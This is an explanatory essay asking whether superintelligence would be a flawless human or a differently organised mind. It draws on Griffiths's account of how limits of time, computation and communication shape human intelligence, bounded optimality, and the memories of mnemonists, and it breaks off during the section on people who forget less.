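# Superintelligence: A Flawless Human or a Different Kind of Mind

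## Two pictures of a mind without human limits

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Any forecast of what such a system would do depends on a picture of how it would think, and two pictures are common.

On the *subtraction view*, the best model of superintelligence is an able human thinker without human flaws and limits such as forgetting, slowness and prejudice. It would think as people do, only better. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the facts that make this view attractive. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, which fire at most some hundreds of times a second, and it has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Modern chips run some ten million times faster, and a supercomputer can be the size of a warehouse. Carlsmith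 thinks it very likely that systems free of the brain's constraints could learn, communicate and reason much better than people can, but does not claim that they would do so in the human way. Still, because people also learn, communicate and reason, it is natural to imagine such a system as a person with a faster brain and a bigger memory.

On the rival *different-mind view*, removing human limits produces a mind that is organised differently, with its own strengths and blind spots. A blind spot is a class of problems on which a mind systematically fails because of how it was built or trained. In his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that artificial minds might easily guard against some human errors and biases but run a higher risk of mistakes that "not even the most hapless human would make".

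Both pictures appear in an early paper on the subject, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good argued that designers would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought before they could build such a machine, and that they would probably build it in man's "own image". Machines would design later machines, and Good declined to predict how: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

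### What the definitions leave open

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The definition most often quoted today, from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of people in "virtually all domains of interest". In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) trace the idea from Good to Bostrom. Because of the word "virtually", a system could meet Bostrom's definition and still do worse than a child at a few things, which Good's "all" rules out.

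A more recent definition takes teams into account. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), an economic model from Google DeepMind, gives every worker, human or machine, a score for each skill and another for how well the worker coordinates with others. In its worked example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Competence is the harmonic mean of the two skill scores, 2/(1/a + 1/b), which is pulled toward the lower score, so a coder or a writer working alone has a competence of only 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 3 at both skills would be more competent than any of these people working alone, but less competent than the team.

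Imas and colleagues call an AI superintelligent if it dominates the *convex hull* of human capabilities, which is the set of average scores that mixtures of people can reach. A mixture's average on a skill never exceeds its best member's score, so an AI beats every mixture on every skill exactly when it beats the best person at each skill. It must code better than the best coder, write better than the best writer and coordinate better than the best coordinator.

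None of the three definitions describes a mechanism. Bostrom made this point explicitly in the 2003 paper, listing a digital computer, a set of networked computers and cultured brain tissue as possible forms. Bostrom's one structural condition is that a superintelligence be integrated enough to count as a single intellect. This excludes little besides loose groups such as the scientific community, with which nobody can hold a real-time conversation. Someone who accepts any of these definitions can therefore hold either view of how a superintelligence would think.

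### Limits and flaws

In everyday talk about human weakness, people don't separate limits from flaws. A *limit* is a bound on a mind's resources, such as time, data, computation, memory or communication. For example, working memory, which holds a phone number between reading and dialling it, can hold only a few items at once. A *flaw* is a departure from a stated standard of good reasoning. Someone who thinks that rain and wind tomorrow is more likely than rain tomorrow has broken a rule of probability, because every day with rain and wind is also a day with rain.

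Limits can cause flaws, but each can also occur without the other. A person who multiplies two six-digit numbers in their head will probably lose a digit somewhere, and a sheet of paper would prevent the error. A chess player with one minute left who plays the best move anyone could find in that time is limited but has not reasoned badly. A calculator with a wrong constant in its program will keep giving wrong answers no matter how much memory it has. Engineers and psychologists can measure limits in bits, seconds or watts, but they can measure flaws only after someone has chosen a standard. The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths groups human limits into those of time, computation and communication.

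Blind spots are a different kind of limit. In one familiar illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, however long the viewer looks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that nobody takes optical illusions as evidence that people lack general intelligence, even though the mistake might look ridiculous to a creature that did not share it.

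### The space of possible minds

The different-mind view needs alternatives to the human mind, and the standard way to describe them comes from Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Birmingham. In 1984 Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", which the science writer Philip Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman considered adults and infants, different cultures, chimpanzees, dogs and mice, and then machines, noting that two identical computers can differ greatly if they run different programs. He argued that the space of minds has many internal divisions and "not two but many extremes". He rejected both a single major boundary between things with minds and things without, and a smooth scale from less mind to more. He proposed exploring the space by describing what each sort of mind can and can't do, and then finding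 out what gives it those abilities.

The space is meant to be very inclusive. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, counts the minds that evolved on Earth, any that evolved elsewhere, those that evolution could have produced but never did, and every AI that people might build. Sloman repeatedly drew a practical lesson from this, urging researchers in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* not to confine themselves to adult humans.

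In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, mapped the space of possible minds. All of humanity is one tiny dot on the map, since members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ very much in design. The region around the dot contains minds that may be far smarter than humans but would still, in some sense, be people. A wider region contains whatever those minds might grow into. All other possible minds, including stranger AIs, are outside these regions. Superintelligence would be close to the dot on the subtraction view and further out on the different-mind view.

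Yudkowsky also calculated that there are up to two to the power of a trillion possible minds whose full design fits into a trillion bits. A claim that all minds do a certain thing therefore has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind does it has that many chances to be true. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats every mind as software, which makes the number of minds infinite.

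These numbers are a good reason to distrust claims about what any intelligent system would surely do, but they give little reason to expect the next system out of a laboratory to be exotic, because engineers do not choose designs at random. What real systems are like depends on what shapes them. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy explains even animal intelligence, a small region of that space, by the particular kind of optimisation that produced it.

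### Profiles

Sloman's advice to describe minds by what they can and can't do leads to the idea of a *capability profile*, a system's levels of performance across many kinds of task, kept separate rather than averaged into one score. The coders and writers above have very simple profiles. The following invented example has three tasks, with performance measured in correct results per hour.

| Task | Skilled person | Machine A | Machine B |
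|---|---|---|---|
| Long multiplications without paper | 4 | 12 | 25 |
| Customer complaints settled | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Cluttered photographs described | 7 | 21 | 14 |
| Average | 5.7 | 17 | 17 |

Machine A does three times as much as the person on every line. It resembles what Bostrom's book calls a speed superintelligence, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes as one that could do what a human does, but faster. Machine B has the same average, but its advantage varies by task. It does twice as much as the person at complaints and photographs and six times as much at arithmetic, which is the person's weakest task and B's strongest. *Jaggedness* means unevenness relative to the human pattern of easy and hard tasks, so B is jagged and A is not.

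Which machine counts as more intelligent depends on how the tasks are weighted. The machines tie with equal weights, but A leads by 17.25 to 15.75 if complaints count twice, and B leads by 19 to 15.75 if multiplications do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because of its unfamiliar mix of strengths and failures. They argue that no choice of weights is better than all the others, and that any single score for intelligence is therefore arbitrary.

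The argument is convincing against ranking A and B relative to each other. It has much less force against ranking either of them above the person, since each beats the person on every line and so would rank higher under any weights. Carlsmith similarly notes that a house can be good along many dimensions and a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. Superintelligence can therefore have a clear meaning even if intelligence is not one quantity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel separately doubt whether any real machine will come out ahead on nearly every line. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine architectures differ.

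### What "flawless human" can mean

Someone who describes superintelligence as a flawless human may have in mind a machine with the same relative strengths as a human, but more capable at everything. Machine A fits that description. The description covers only results, so A could be a simulated brain on fast hardware or machinery quite unlike a brain that its makers adjusted until its strengths fell into the human pattern. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts like people and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. A's scores establish only outward familiarity.

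The phrase may instead mean a mind that follows the same steps as human thought but never skips one or gets one wrong. Such a mind would never lose a digit in a long multiplication. It would still see the two lines with arrowheads as unequal in length, because human vision produces that illusion when it is working normally.

"Flawless human" may instead mean only the absence of errors, whatever the process. The word "human" then adds nothing, and even thinking is not required, since a correctly printed multiplication table contains no errors. This reading also needs a standard for what counts as an error. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain for a day that turns out dry may have made the best use of the evidence, and so made no error by that standard. A standard of never being surprised would require forecasters to know things that the evidence does not contain.

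One of these readings can be true while another is false, so a reason to believe one is not by itself a reason to believe another. In particular, even if a superintelligence makes no mistakes, it does not follow that it will think like a person who makes none.

Machine B can give the same answers as a person while using a very different method. Suppose the person multiplies column by column, carrying digits, while B looks up the logarithms of the two numbers, adds them and converts the sum back. An examiner who marks only the answers cannot tell the methods apart as long as both succeed, but the methods produce different errors. A person who forgets to carry a one may get a single digit wrong anywhere in the number, while a machine whose table of logarithms is too coarse gets the leading digits right and the last ones wrong. Now suppose B were a thousand times faster and more accurate than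 any human being, both at multiplication and at complaints, photographs and every other task. It would be a superintelligence on all three definitions, provided it was integrated enough to be one intellect. It would still be a different kind of mind, and its rare errors would still fall where a human checker would not think to look.

A defender of the subtraction view can fairly reply that a choice between columns and logarithms is a detail. If every difference in mechanism counted, the different-mind view would be true but trivial, since even a neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain in silicon would be a different mind. The different-mind view is interesting only as a claim about organisation, meaning what a system stores, how it breaks up a problem, which tasks are easy for it and where it fails. The subtraction view also becomes trivial if it predicts only that a superintelligence will usually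 be right.

### What each view needs in order to be true

Removing a human limit can change which methods people use as well as how often they make mistakes. Pencil and paper relieve working memory, for example, and people use them to do long algebra that hardly anyone attempts in their head. Subtraction assumes that human limits can be removed one at a time without changing the rest of the mind. This sometimes seems true, since a person using pencil and paper still thinks like a person.

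The DeepMind model gives a small, exact example of both outcomes, although for firms rather than minds. In Imas and colleagues' worked example, output per worker first rises with the size of the firm, as people divide up the work, and then falls, as keeping in touch with colleagues takes up attention. The best size is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1, where c is the workers' average score for coordination. Competence is not in the formula, so doubling every worker's skills doubles the firm's output without changing its best size. Raising c from 0.75 to 0.95 increases the best size from 6 workers to 34, and once c reaches 1 there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. Lifting the limit on competence therefore gives the same firm with more output, while lifting the limit on coordination gives a different firm. The economists chose the equations that produce this result, but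 for a mind, somebody has to find out which human limits behave like competence and which like coordination.

The subtraction view also assumes a single standard of perfect thinking, which humans approximate. Without one, "remove the flaws" has no definite result. If such a standard exists, correcting errors moves every mind towards the same answers, much as every correct method of multiplication gives the same product. Those minds could still use different methods, so a common standard would establish the "no errors" reading of the flawless human but leave the "human processes" reading open. If there are several standards, or if doing better by one means doing worse by another, a mind could lose every human failing and acquire others.

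The different-mind view combines two claims that need separate support: that a superintelligence would be organised differently from a human mind, and that it would have its own blind spots. The first requires that human limits shape human methods so deeply that a mind without those limits would not use the same methods. The second requires that a system without human limits would still fall systematically short of any standard that covers all problems. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, since a mind could be organised nothing like a human one and have no blind spots.

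## What human limits of time, computation and communication do

Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that limits of time, computation and communication determine which problems a human mind has to solve, and that much of what people call intelligence consists of solutions to those problems. People live for a few decades, each has a single brain of fixed capacity, and nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. A machine without these limits has different problems to solve and may not need the same solutions.

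These limits also make each other worse. More computation would partly make up for a short life, and people could get it by pooling their brains, but they can do that only by talking, writing and showing. Griffiths called this "making honking noises at each other" in the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 233 Tom Griffiths* (2026). An AI system can learn from far more data, run on more computers when it needs them and pass on what it has learned by copying it, so he expects the result to be "just a different kind of intelligence".

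### Time and inductive bias

Even a long life contains less than a million hours of experience, and some things have to be learned much faster than that. A person who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would be killed before seeing them all. People have to start with good guesses to learn so much from such limited experience.

Computer scientists call such guesses *inductive bias*, a term for anything that influences a learner's conclusions other than the data. A gazelle that runs soon after birth relies heavily on inductive bias, while a robot that learns to move its joints by trial and error relies on data.

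Although "bias" usually means a fault, a bias can make a learner more accurate when it has little data. Suppose that the true average of some quantity is 1 and that single measurements scatter around it with a variance of 4 (the variance is the average squared distance from the mean). The average of n measurements then has an expected squared error of 4/n. A biased learner halves that average, perhaps because large values have often turned out to be flukes. The halved estimate centres on 0.5 instead of 1, which adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the error however many measurements there are. But halving also cuts the error from scatter to a quarter of its size, or 1/n, so the biased estimate has the smaller expected error when there are fewer than 12 measurements.

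| Measurements | Squared error of the average | Squared error of half the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

Halving the average helps someone who will only ever see two measurements, but for someone who will see a hundred, it gives more than six times the error of the plain average. Whether this bias helps also depends on the true average. If that were 10, halving would raise the error with two measurements from 2 to 25.5. The no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory prove that no bias suits every possible world.

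A defender of the subtraction view can reasonably reply that the learner should shrink the estimate less as data come in. Suppose someone starts with the belief that the true average probably lies near 0, in a bell curve with a variance of 1, and then applies Bayes' rule, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. They will multiply the average of the measurements by n/(n + 4), which is one third after two measurements and 0.96 after a hundred. The same method then works at both ends of the table, so lifting the limit gives the learner more information without changing how it learns.

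The answer works if the bias is a belief that the learner can revise. But a bias built into how the learner processes information, such as the one behind the arrowhead illusion, does not fade as evidence accumulates.

Griffiths's *The Laws of Thought* looks for principles that "might apply to any mind, anywhere in the universe" (quoted in American Scientist's 2026 review). Bayes' rule is a leading candidate, and he said on the podcast Mindscape that he would expect something like it to explain how aliens learn. But exact Bayesian calculation usually takes too much computation, so real minds approximate it. There are many ways to do that, and which one suits a mind depends on its limits.

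People's biases must come partly from outside their own experience, and Griffiths points to evolution as a source. He compares it to *metalearning*, a technique for training the starting point of a neural network. In an inner loop, each copy of the network learns a different task from a little data. In an outer loop, a program adjusts the starting point they share to minimize their total error after this brief learning. Evolution corresponds to the outer loop and a lifetime to the inner one. Griffiths notes that such tuning only makes sense if each learner's data are limited.

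A limited lifespan also affects when exploring is worthwhile. Suppose a visitor to a town knows a restaurant worth 7 points and sees another that is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2. For a single dinner, the familiar restaurant is better, because the new one is worth only 6 on average. For two dinners, it is better to try the new one first and return only if it is good, which gives an average total of 14.5 instead of 14. Information is more valuable to someone with more chances to use it, so Griffiths expects people to explore when young and rely on what they know when old. This may help to explain why humans have the kind of childhood they do. An agent that lived forever would have no reason to stop exploring at any particular age.

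Language models learn from far more data than a person could encounter in a lifetime. Griffiths told the Mindscape podcast that a child learns to use language from about five years of exposure, while the text that companies use to train a large language model is equivalent to between 5,000 and 50,000 years of continuous speech. He attributes the difference to inductive bias. Engineers could in principle build better biases into their systems, but over the past fifty years they have found it easier to add data and computing power.

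More data does not make the machine learn like a human, however, because inductive bias affects both how much data a learner needs and which of the many solutions that fit the data it reaches. Two learners can agree on every case they have seen and disagree on the next one. Griffiths told Brain Inspired that people will detect the differences between human and machine learners only in situations unlike the training data.

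If the argument is right, a machine short of data should also need strong biases again, whatever its other advantages. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested a case of this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* by fixing the amount of text that a language model could learn from and putting no limit on computation. The best setting for weight decay was 30 times the usual one. Weight decay pulls the numbers inside a network towards zero during training, much as the biased learner pulls an estimate towards zero. Stronger weight decay and other changes, such as combining several models, let them match their baseline with about a fifth of the data. The prediction holds, but the bias that scarce data brought back is a preference for small numbers, which is hardly a human prejudice.

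### Computation and subgoals

People who solve a Rubik's cube quickly memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred fixed sequences of turns and work in stages, such as completing one side. Their methods take around 50 moves. Mathematicians have used a great deal of computation to show that no scrambled cube needs more than 20. The human method fits in a short booklet, but the shortest solutions have little structure to learn, and Griffiths describes them as stored in a gigantic lookup table.

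A person who never made a wrong turn would still need about 50 moves, because the method itself takes that many. To get down to 20, the solver has to give up the method, including the completed side and all the other stages that make sense to a human observer.

Griffiths thinks that subgoals in general result from limited computation. With enough computation, a planner could work all the way to the final goal without aiming for anything on the way. His example is Go programs, which have sometimes seemed alien to experts who could not see what a move was for. The programs chose moves likely to bring a small advantage many steps later, whether or not those moves achieved anything a player would recognise as a goal. Go programs have a lot of computation, but it is finite, so recognisable subgoals can disappear well before computation becomes unlimited.

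*Rational metareasoning* is a theory of when a shortcut of this kind is worth taking. Classical decision theory tells an agent to choose the action with the highest expected utility and ignores the effort of working out which action that is. A rational metareasoner chooses among computations as well, and picks the one with the highest value of

(expected utility of the action it leads to) − (cost of the computation).

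When no further computation is worth its cost, the agent should stop thinking and act.

In a hypothetical planning problem with ten steps and three options at each step, a full search examines 3¹⁰ = 59,049 end positions and finds a plan worth 10. A planner who first chooses a halfway point needs only two searches of five steps, with 3⁵ = 243 end positions each. The resulting plan is worth 9, because the best route does not pass through the chosen halfway point.

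| Cost per position | Full search | Two searches with a subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 − 59.05 = −49.05 | 9 − 0.49 = 8.51 |
| 0.000001 | 10 − 0.06 = 9.94 | 9 − 0.0005 = 9.00 |

Using the subgoal works much better at the higher cost, while the full search works much better at the lower one. The two are equally good at a cost of about 0.000017 per position. If a planner's costs fell below that and it kept using the subgoal, it would be making a mistake, even though using the subgoal had been right before.

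*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people choose subgoals in this way. In the paper's example, someone walking from work to the post office for the first time might plan to go by way of a familiar café, even if that makes the walk a little longer, because the route from there is easier to work out. In the model, a good set of subgoals keeps both the route's length and the search's running time low, averaged over all the trips a person might have to make.

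The experiment involved 806 people and 30 networks of connected places. The model fitted their choices better than rival theories in which people find subgoals by working out the structure of their environment or by looking for a compact description of good behaviour. A simpler rule, choosing places that lie on many of the shortest routes, fitted best. Correa and colleagues use their model to justify this rule as an approximation that takes little computation.

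This is fairly good evidence that the effort of planning influences human subgoals, but the success of the simple rule leaves some doubt. A town's only bridge lies on many routes, however clever the traveller. An unlimited planner would also know that the bridge mattered, but it wouldn't need to plan as far as the bridge before planning the rest of the journey. Subgoals also don't help every limited planner. Correa and colleagues found that a subgoal reduced the work of two systematic search methods, but made a planner that wandered at random take longer.

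Limited computation also gives people a reason to reuse what they have worked out. A person who has learned to solve one problem can apply the method to part of another, whereas a planner with unlimited computation could start from scratch each time and lose nothing. *Less is More* (Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar view, drawing on neuroscience and developmental psychology. It argues that people split problems into simpler ones, and organise knowledge into levels of abstraction, because the brain has a tight energy budget and a small working memory.

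Griffiths uses the same trade-off to explain what he calls the human paradox. Psychologists tend to see people as error-prone decision-makers, while computer scientists admire how many different problems people can solve with such limited resources. Under *resource rationality*, an approach Griffiths helped develop, people are judged by how well they use the resources they have. Someone facing a decision may imagine two or three possible outcomes instead of all of them. The resulting errors are flaws under classical decision theory, but this may be the best method for a brain with limited time. If so, many human errors and much human skill come from the same shortcuts, and anyone who wants to remove the errors has to explain what will replace the shortcuts.

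*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* raises a difficulty for this defence of human thinking. A problem is intractable if the work of solving it grows so fast with its size that no realistic agent could finish. Resource rationality assumes that evolution has fitted the mind to its surroundings, though it doesn't require people to solve intractable problems in their heads. The paper proves that this fitting problem is itself intractable. We therefore can't assume that human shortcuts are the best possible ones for a brain of this size. Evolution may still have found good ones, which is enough for Griffiths's argument about limits. But some human habits are probably just poor solutions, and the subtraction view is right about those, because a designer could correct them without changing much else.

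### Communication and culture

When a tiger eats a person, it also destroys everything the person has learned. Griffiths points out that being eaten might not be a bad outcome for a system that could first send its experience to another copy of itself.

People cannot copy information directly from one brain to another, and he describes language as a way of coming closer to doing so. Teaching gives learners with little time the best available data. Writing preserves knowledge beyond a single lifespan, and the division of labour lets each person learn a narrower subject in more depth. Some researchers think speakers combine familiar words into new sentences because people have little time to pass knowledge on. On this account, corporations, scientific journals and schools are all ways of working around the inability to copy information directly between brains.

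In this way, groups of people can solve problems that no member could solve alone. Griffiths compares the process to an algorithm called the particle filter. Imagine a thousand villagers, each with one theory about when to plant. After every harvest, some young people replace older villagers, and they prefer to learn from those whose theories predicted the harvest well. After many harvests, the share of villagers who hold a theory comes close to the probability Bayes' rule would give it given all the harvests, even though no villager has seen them all or done the calculation. A single mind that could remember every harvest and weigh every theory would not need the villagers or their choice of teachers.

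Griffiths concludes that AI systems need language and teaching only if they consist of separate agents that cannot read each other's states. But in discussing language models, he told Brain Inspired that language has turned out to be a very useful material for intelligence, because it builds complex structures out of simple parts. If so, a mind that never needed to communicate might still have a reason to think in something like sentences.

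The argument has a more general gap, because all vertebrates share the human limits, as Griffiths notes. A cat has one brain, a short life and no way to copy its memories into another cat, yet cats have no grammar or schools. The limits make language and culture useful, but something else has to make them possible. Lifting a limit may therefore remove the reason for a human trait, but imposing that limit on a machine won't necessarily produce the trait.

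### Better machines and different programs

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives an exact form to the idea that the best way to think depends on the thinker's resources. It starts from perfect rationality, which requires an agent to take the action with the highest expected utility at every moment. No real agent can do this in a complicated world, because working out the best action takes time. For example, a chess program might be certain to find the right move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long to find it.

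Bounded optimality is a proposed standard that real machines can meet. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if no other program for its machine would do better, on average, in the environments it will face. The best program l maximises V(l, M, E), its average performance on machine M in the set of environments E. Because the definition includes M, changing the machine can change which program is best.

Their simplest example has three rules for choosing an action. The first gives a result worth 0.2 in 2 seconds, the second gives 0.5 in 5 seconds, and the third gives 0.7 in 7 seconds. If the decision is due after 4 seconds, only the first rule finishes in time, so it is the best program. On a machine twice as fast, the third rule takes 3.5 seconds and becomes the best. The first rule would still make no mistakes on the new machine and would finish in 1 second, but its result would still be worth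 only 0.2.

An agent often does not know when it will have to act. The best program may then run a quick rule first, as a fallback, and slower rules if time allows. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads addresses to sort letters arriving at irregular intervals. At the best working speed, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of rules did about 7 per cent better than the best single rule. People also make snap judgements and later improve on them, and this result suggests that this is a good design for an agent that may have to act at any moment. A machine that could always finish its slowest rule in time would gain nothing from the quick ones.

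However, a better machine does not always need a new program. Russell and Subramanian also construct a general program that runs longer and longer methods in turn. In the letter-sorting simulation, this program on a machine four times as fast beat the best specialised program on the original machine at every arrival rate they tried. They speculate that good designs remain much the same over a wide range of speeds, except on machines so small that any change matters or so powerful that they can compute the ideal decision. This supports the subtraction view somewhat, since a mind moderately faster than a human one might keep a human design. The support is weaker for a mind millions of times faster, on problems where that speed is enough to compute the ideal decision.

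Even then, a powerful mind could keep using human methods. It could solve the cube in 50 moves to show a child how, or plan a journey by way of the café because its companions wanted coffee. Griffiths's argument shows that the original reason for a method is gone, but there can be new reasons to use it. In the planning example, though, a mind that can compute with almost no effort loses about one point in ten whenever it uses the subgoal, so it would need a new reason each time.

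### The limits that AI systems have

So far the comparison has been with machines that are free of some human limit, but every real machine has limits. Suppose the plan has twenty steps instead of ten. A full search then has 3²⁰ end positions, or about 3.5 billion. If examining each one subtracts 0.000001 from the plan's value, the full search subtracts about 3,487 from a plan worth perhaps 10 or 20. Using a subgoal to split the plan into two ten-step searches subtracts only 0.12, so the same machine that had no use for a subgoal when the plan was short now does better with one. Even if the amount subtracted per position were a thousand times smaller, a full search would be worthwhile for plans only about six steps longer.

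A superintelligence facing hard enough problems would therefore probably have subgoals too. They would be further apart than human ones, ten steps instead of five in this example, and a person watching it carry out the plan might still not know what a given step was for.

Current AI systems have to economise in the same way. Language models usually do better on hard problems if they write out their reasoning before they answer, but every extra word costs money and makes the user wait. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) trained models to weigh the benefit of reasoning against its length. For each question, a model wrote four chains of reasoning. The researchers scored each chain by how much it raised the probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for length, then trained the model on the chains that scored above average.

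With the new method, one model with eight billion adjustable numbers averaged 63.5 per cent on science, mathematics, logic and common-sense questions and wrote about 146 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each. With a standard training method that rewards only correct answers, it averaged 61.9 per cent and wrote about 215 tokens. The new method also increased the difference in length between the models' reasoning on hard questions and on easy ones. People also think longest about what they find hard, and a similar pattern appeared in the models once the trainers penalised longer reasoning.

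Memory is limited as well. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context*, and long tasks exceed that limit. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic recommended condensing the conversation so far, having the model keep notes, and handing parts of the work to other agents, according to a summary on joshuaberkowitz.us. Office workers, whose working memory is also small, do much the same with minutes, notebooks and colleagues.

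Agents that share a task have to communicate. According to *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), deployed systems coordinate only through natural language, as people do. Researchers have been looking for alternatives because writing and rereading messages is slow, and *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) notes that a message may leave out useful details. The main alternative is to pass on a model's *key-value cache*, the numbers it computes from the text it has processed and uses to produce each new word.

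In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), agents work in a chain and pass on a growing cache, and only the last agent produces text. In *Think Before You Speak*, Khare (2026) combined the caches of different models without extra training, and the receiving model began its answer up to 12.2 times sooner than it did with text. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, one model received the caches of two others that had each read different documents. That model answered questions better than when it received text messages or had all the documents itself.

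These experiments support Griffiths's claim that language is a response to a limit that machines need not share, but they also show that machines have their own communication limits. *Agent Primitives* (2026) explains that simply joining two caches works when both agents have the same internal parameters, as copies of a single model do, while different models need some way to translate between their caches. *A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) treats the choice between text and caches as a problem of allocating limited resources. Human colleagues still need the result in words because they cannot use a cache.

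Few machines face all three human limits at once, because engineers can usually remove one of them by plugging the machine into a power supply, giving it a single task or letting a person supervise it. Griffiths's best example of one that does is a space probe. It has little power and a slow, narrow link to Earth, and it has to draw its own conclusions from whatever data it can gather. He expects it to have something like human characteristics.

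## Whether a person without limits would remain a human mind

None of the machines considered so far began as a person. A defender of the subtraction view could make a stronger case by starting with a working copy of a human brain and removing its limits one at a time. The copy would clearly think like a human at first.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out the case that such a copy is possible. The brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour, and the simulation will be a human-level artificial intelligence. The argument measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so it does not depend on whether a simulated brain would have a mind. Some philosophers say it would not, and Chalmers disagrees with them. He expects these *emulations* to have the same basic values as the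 people they were copied from.

Emulation by itself stops at the human level, though. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Emulation is not obviously extendible, because past a certain point, improving it only makes the copy more faithful to the original brain. To exceed human intelligence, engineers would have to change the copy, and whether it stayed human would depend on what else each change altered.

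### Removing the limits one at a time

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. With enough hardware, engineers could build a speed or collective superintelligence from unaltered copies of a human mind, but they would have to alter the copies to build a quality superintelligence.

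Suppose the first step is to run the copy 10,000 times faster. Each thought still follows from the one before as it would have in the original, so this step is the easiest for the subtraction view to explain. Chalmers stipulates that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence. But although the copy would still think like a person, it could hardly live like one, because its surroundings would not speed up. A friend's four-second sentence would seem to last about eleven hours, and Bostrom expects such a fast mind to prefer digital work and the company of other fast minds.

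The copy would also experience eighty years in about three days, so the engineers would have to deal with its lifespan almost at once. Nobody knows what a human brain would do with a thousand years of experience. An exact copy has only as many connections as the original, so new memories would presumably crowd out old ones. By age one thousand, the copy might remember little of its first century unless the engineers gave it more storage.

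To remember everything, the copy would need a new way to choose among its memories as well as more storage. People recall things by association, and a familiar name brings back only a few episodes partly because the rest have faded. If nothing faded, a name heard ten thousand times would lead to ten thousand episodes.

Expanding working memory is harder still. Someone who holds four items in mind has six pairs to compare, while someone who holds 400 has 79,800. The engineers would have to decide how the copy divided its attention among so many pairs, and they could not find the answer in the original brain, which never held that many items at once. People get by with a small working memory by grouping digits into dates, or chess pieces into familiar formations, and the copy would have much less use for these habits.

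Copying seems simpler. A thousand copies that talk to each other are an odd organisation of people. If three independent advisers are each wrong one time in five, their majority is wrong about one time in ten. Three copies of one adviser tend to be wrong at the same times, and if they always are, their majority is still wrong one time in five.

Merging the copies back into one mind is a bigger change. Suppose one copy spends a day in Lagos while another spends it in Lima, and engineers then combine their memories. The merged mind would remember being in both cities at the same time. If one copy had learned to trust a colleague and the other had learned to distrust her, the merged mind would have both attitudes and good grounds for each. Human memory is organised around one body that is in one place at a time, so a mind that merged its copies every evening would need to organise its memories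 differently.

The subtraction view is therefore plausible for speed and copying, which don't change how thought works. It is less plausible for working memory and merging, because engineers would have to invent mechanisms that no brain has. Forgetting is the only case with some evidence, since a few people forget much less than others.

### People who forget less

The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man he called S. for almost thirty years and described him in *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968). S. could repeat long tables of numbers and lists of nonsense syllables, sometimes more than fifteen years after he learned them. He turned each item into a vivid image, helped by synaesthesia, which made him experience sounds as having colours and tastes.

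The images caused him other problems. S. had trouble recognising faces because their expressions kept changing, and poetry confused him because every word called up its own picture. Luria reports that S. once used his usual laborious method to memorise a table whose rows ran 1 2 3 4, then 2 3 4 5, then 3 4 5 6, without noticing the pattern.

Jorge Luis Borges had already imagined a more extreme case in his story "Funes the Memorious" (1942). Funes remembers everything, and it bothers him that a dog seen from the side at 3.14 has the same name as the same dog seen from the front at 3.15. The narrator suspects that Funes cannot really think, because thinking means forgetting differences. The story only illustrates this idea, and S. is weak evidence for it because he was one man and his difficulties may have come from his imagery rather than from how little he forgot.

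People with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) allow a better test, because researchers can compare a group of them with other people. Given a date as far back as the middle of their childhood, people with HSAM can say what day of the week it was and what they did that day. The details that researchers can check are right 97 per cent of the time. Most people with HSAM seem to use no deliberate technique, and they get average scores on ordinary laboratory tests of memory.

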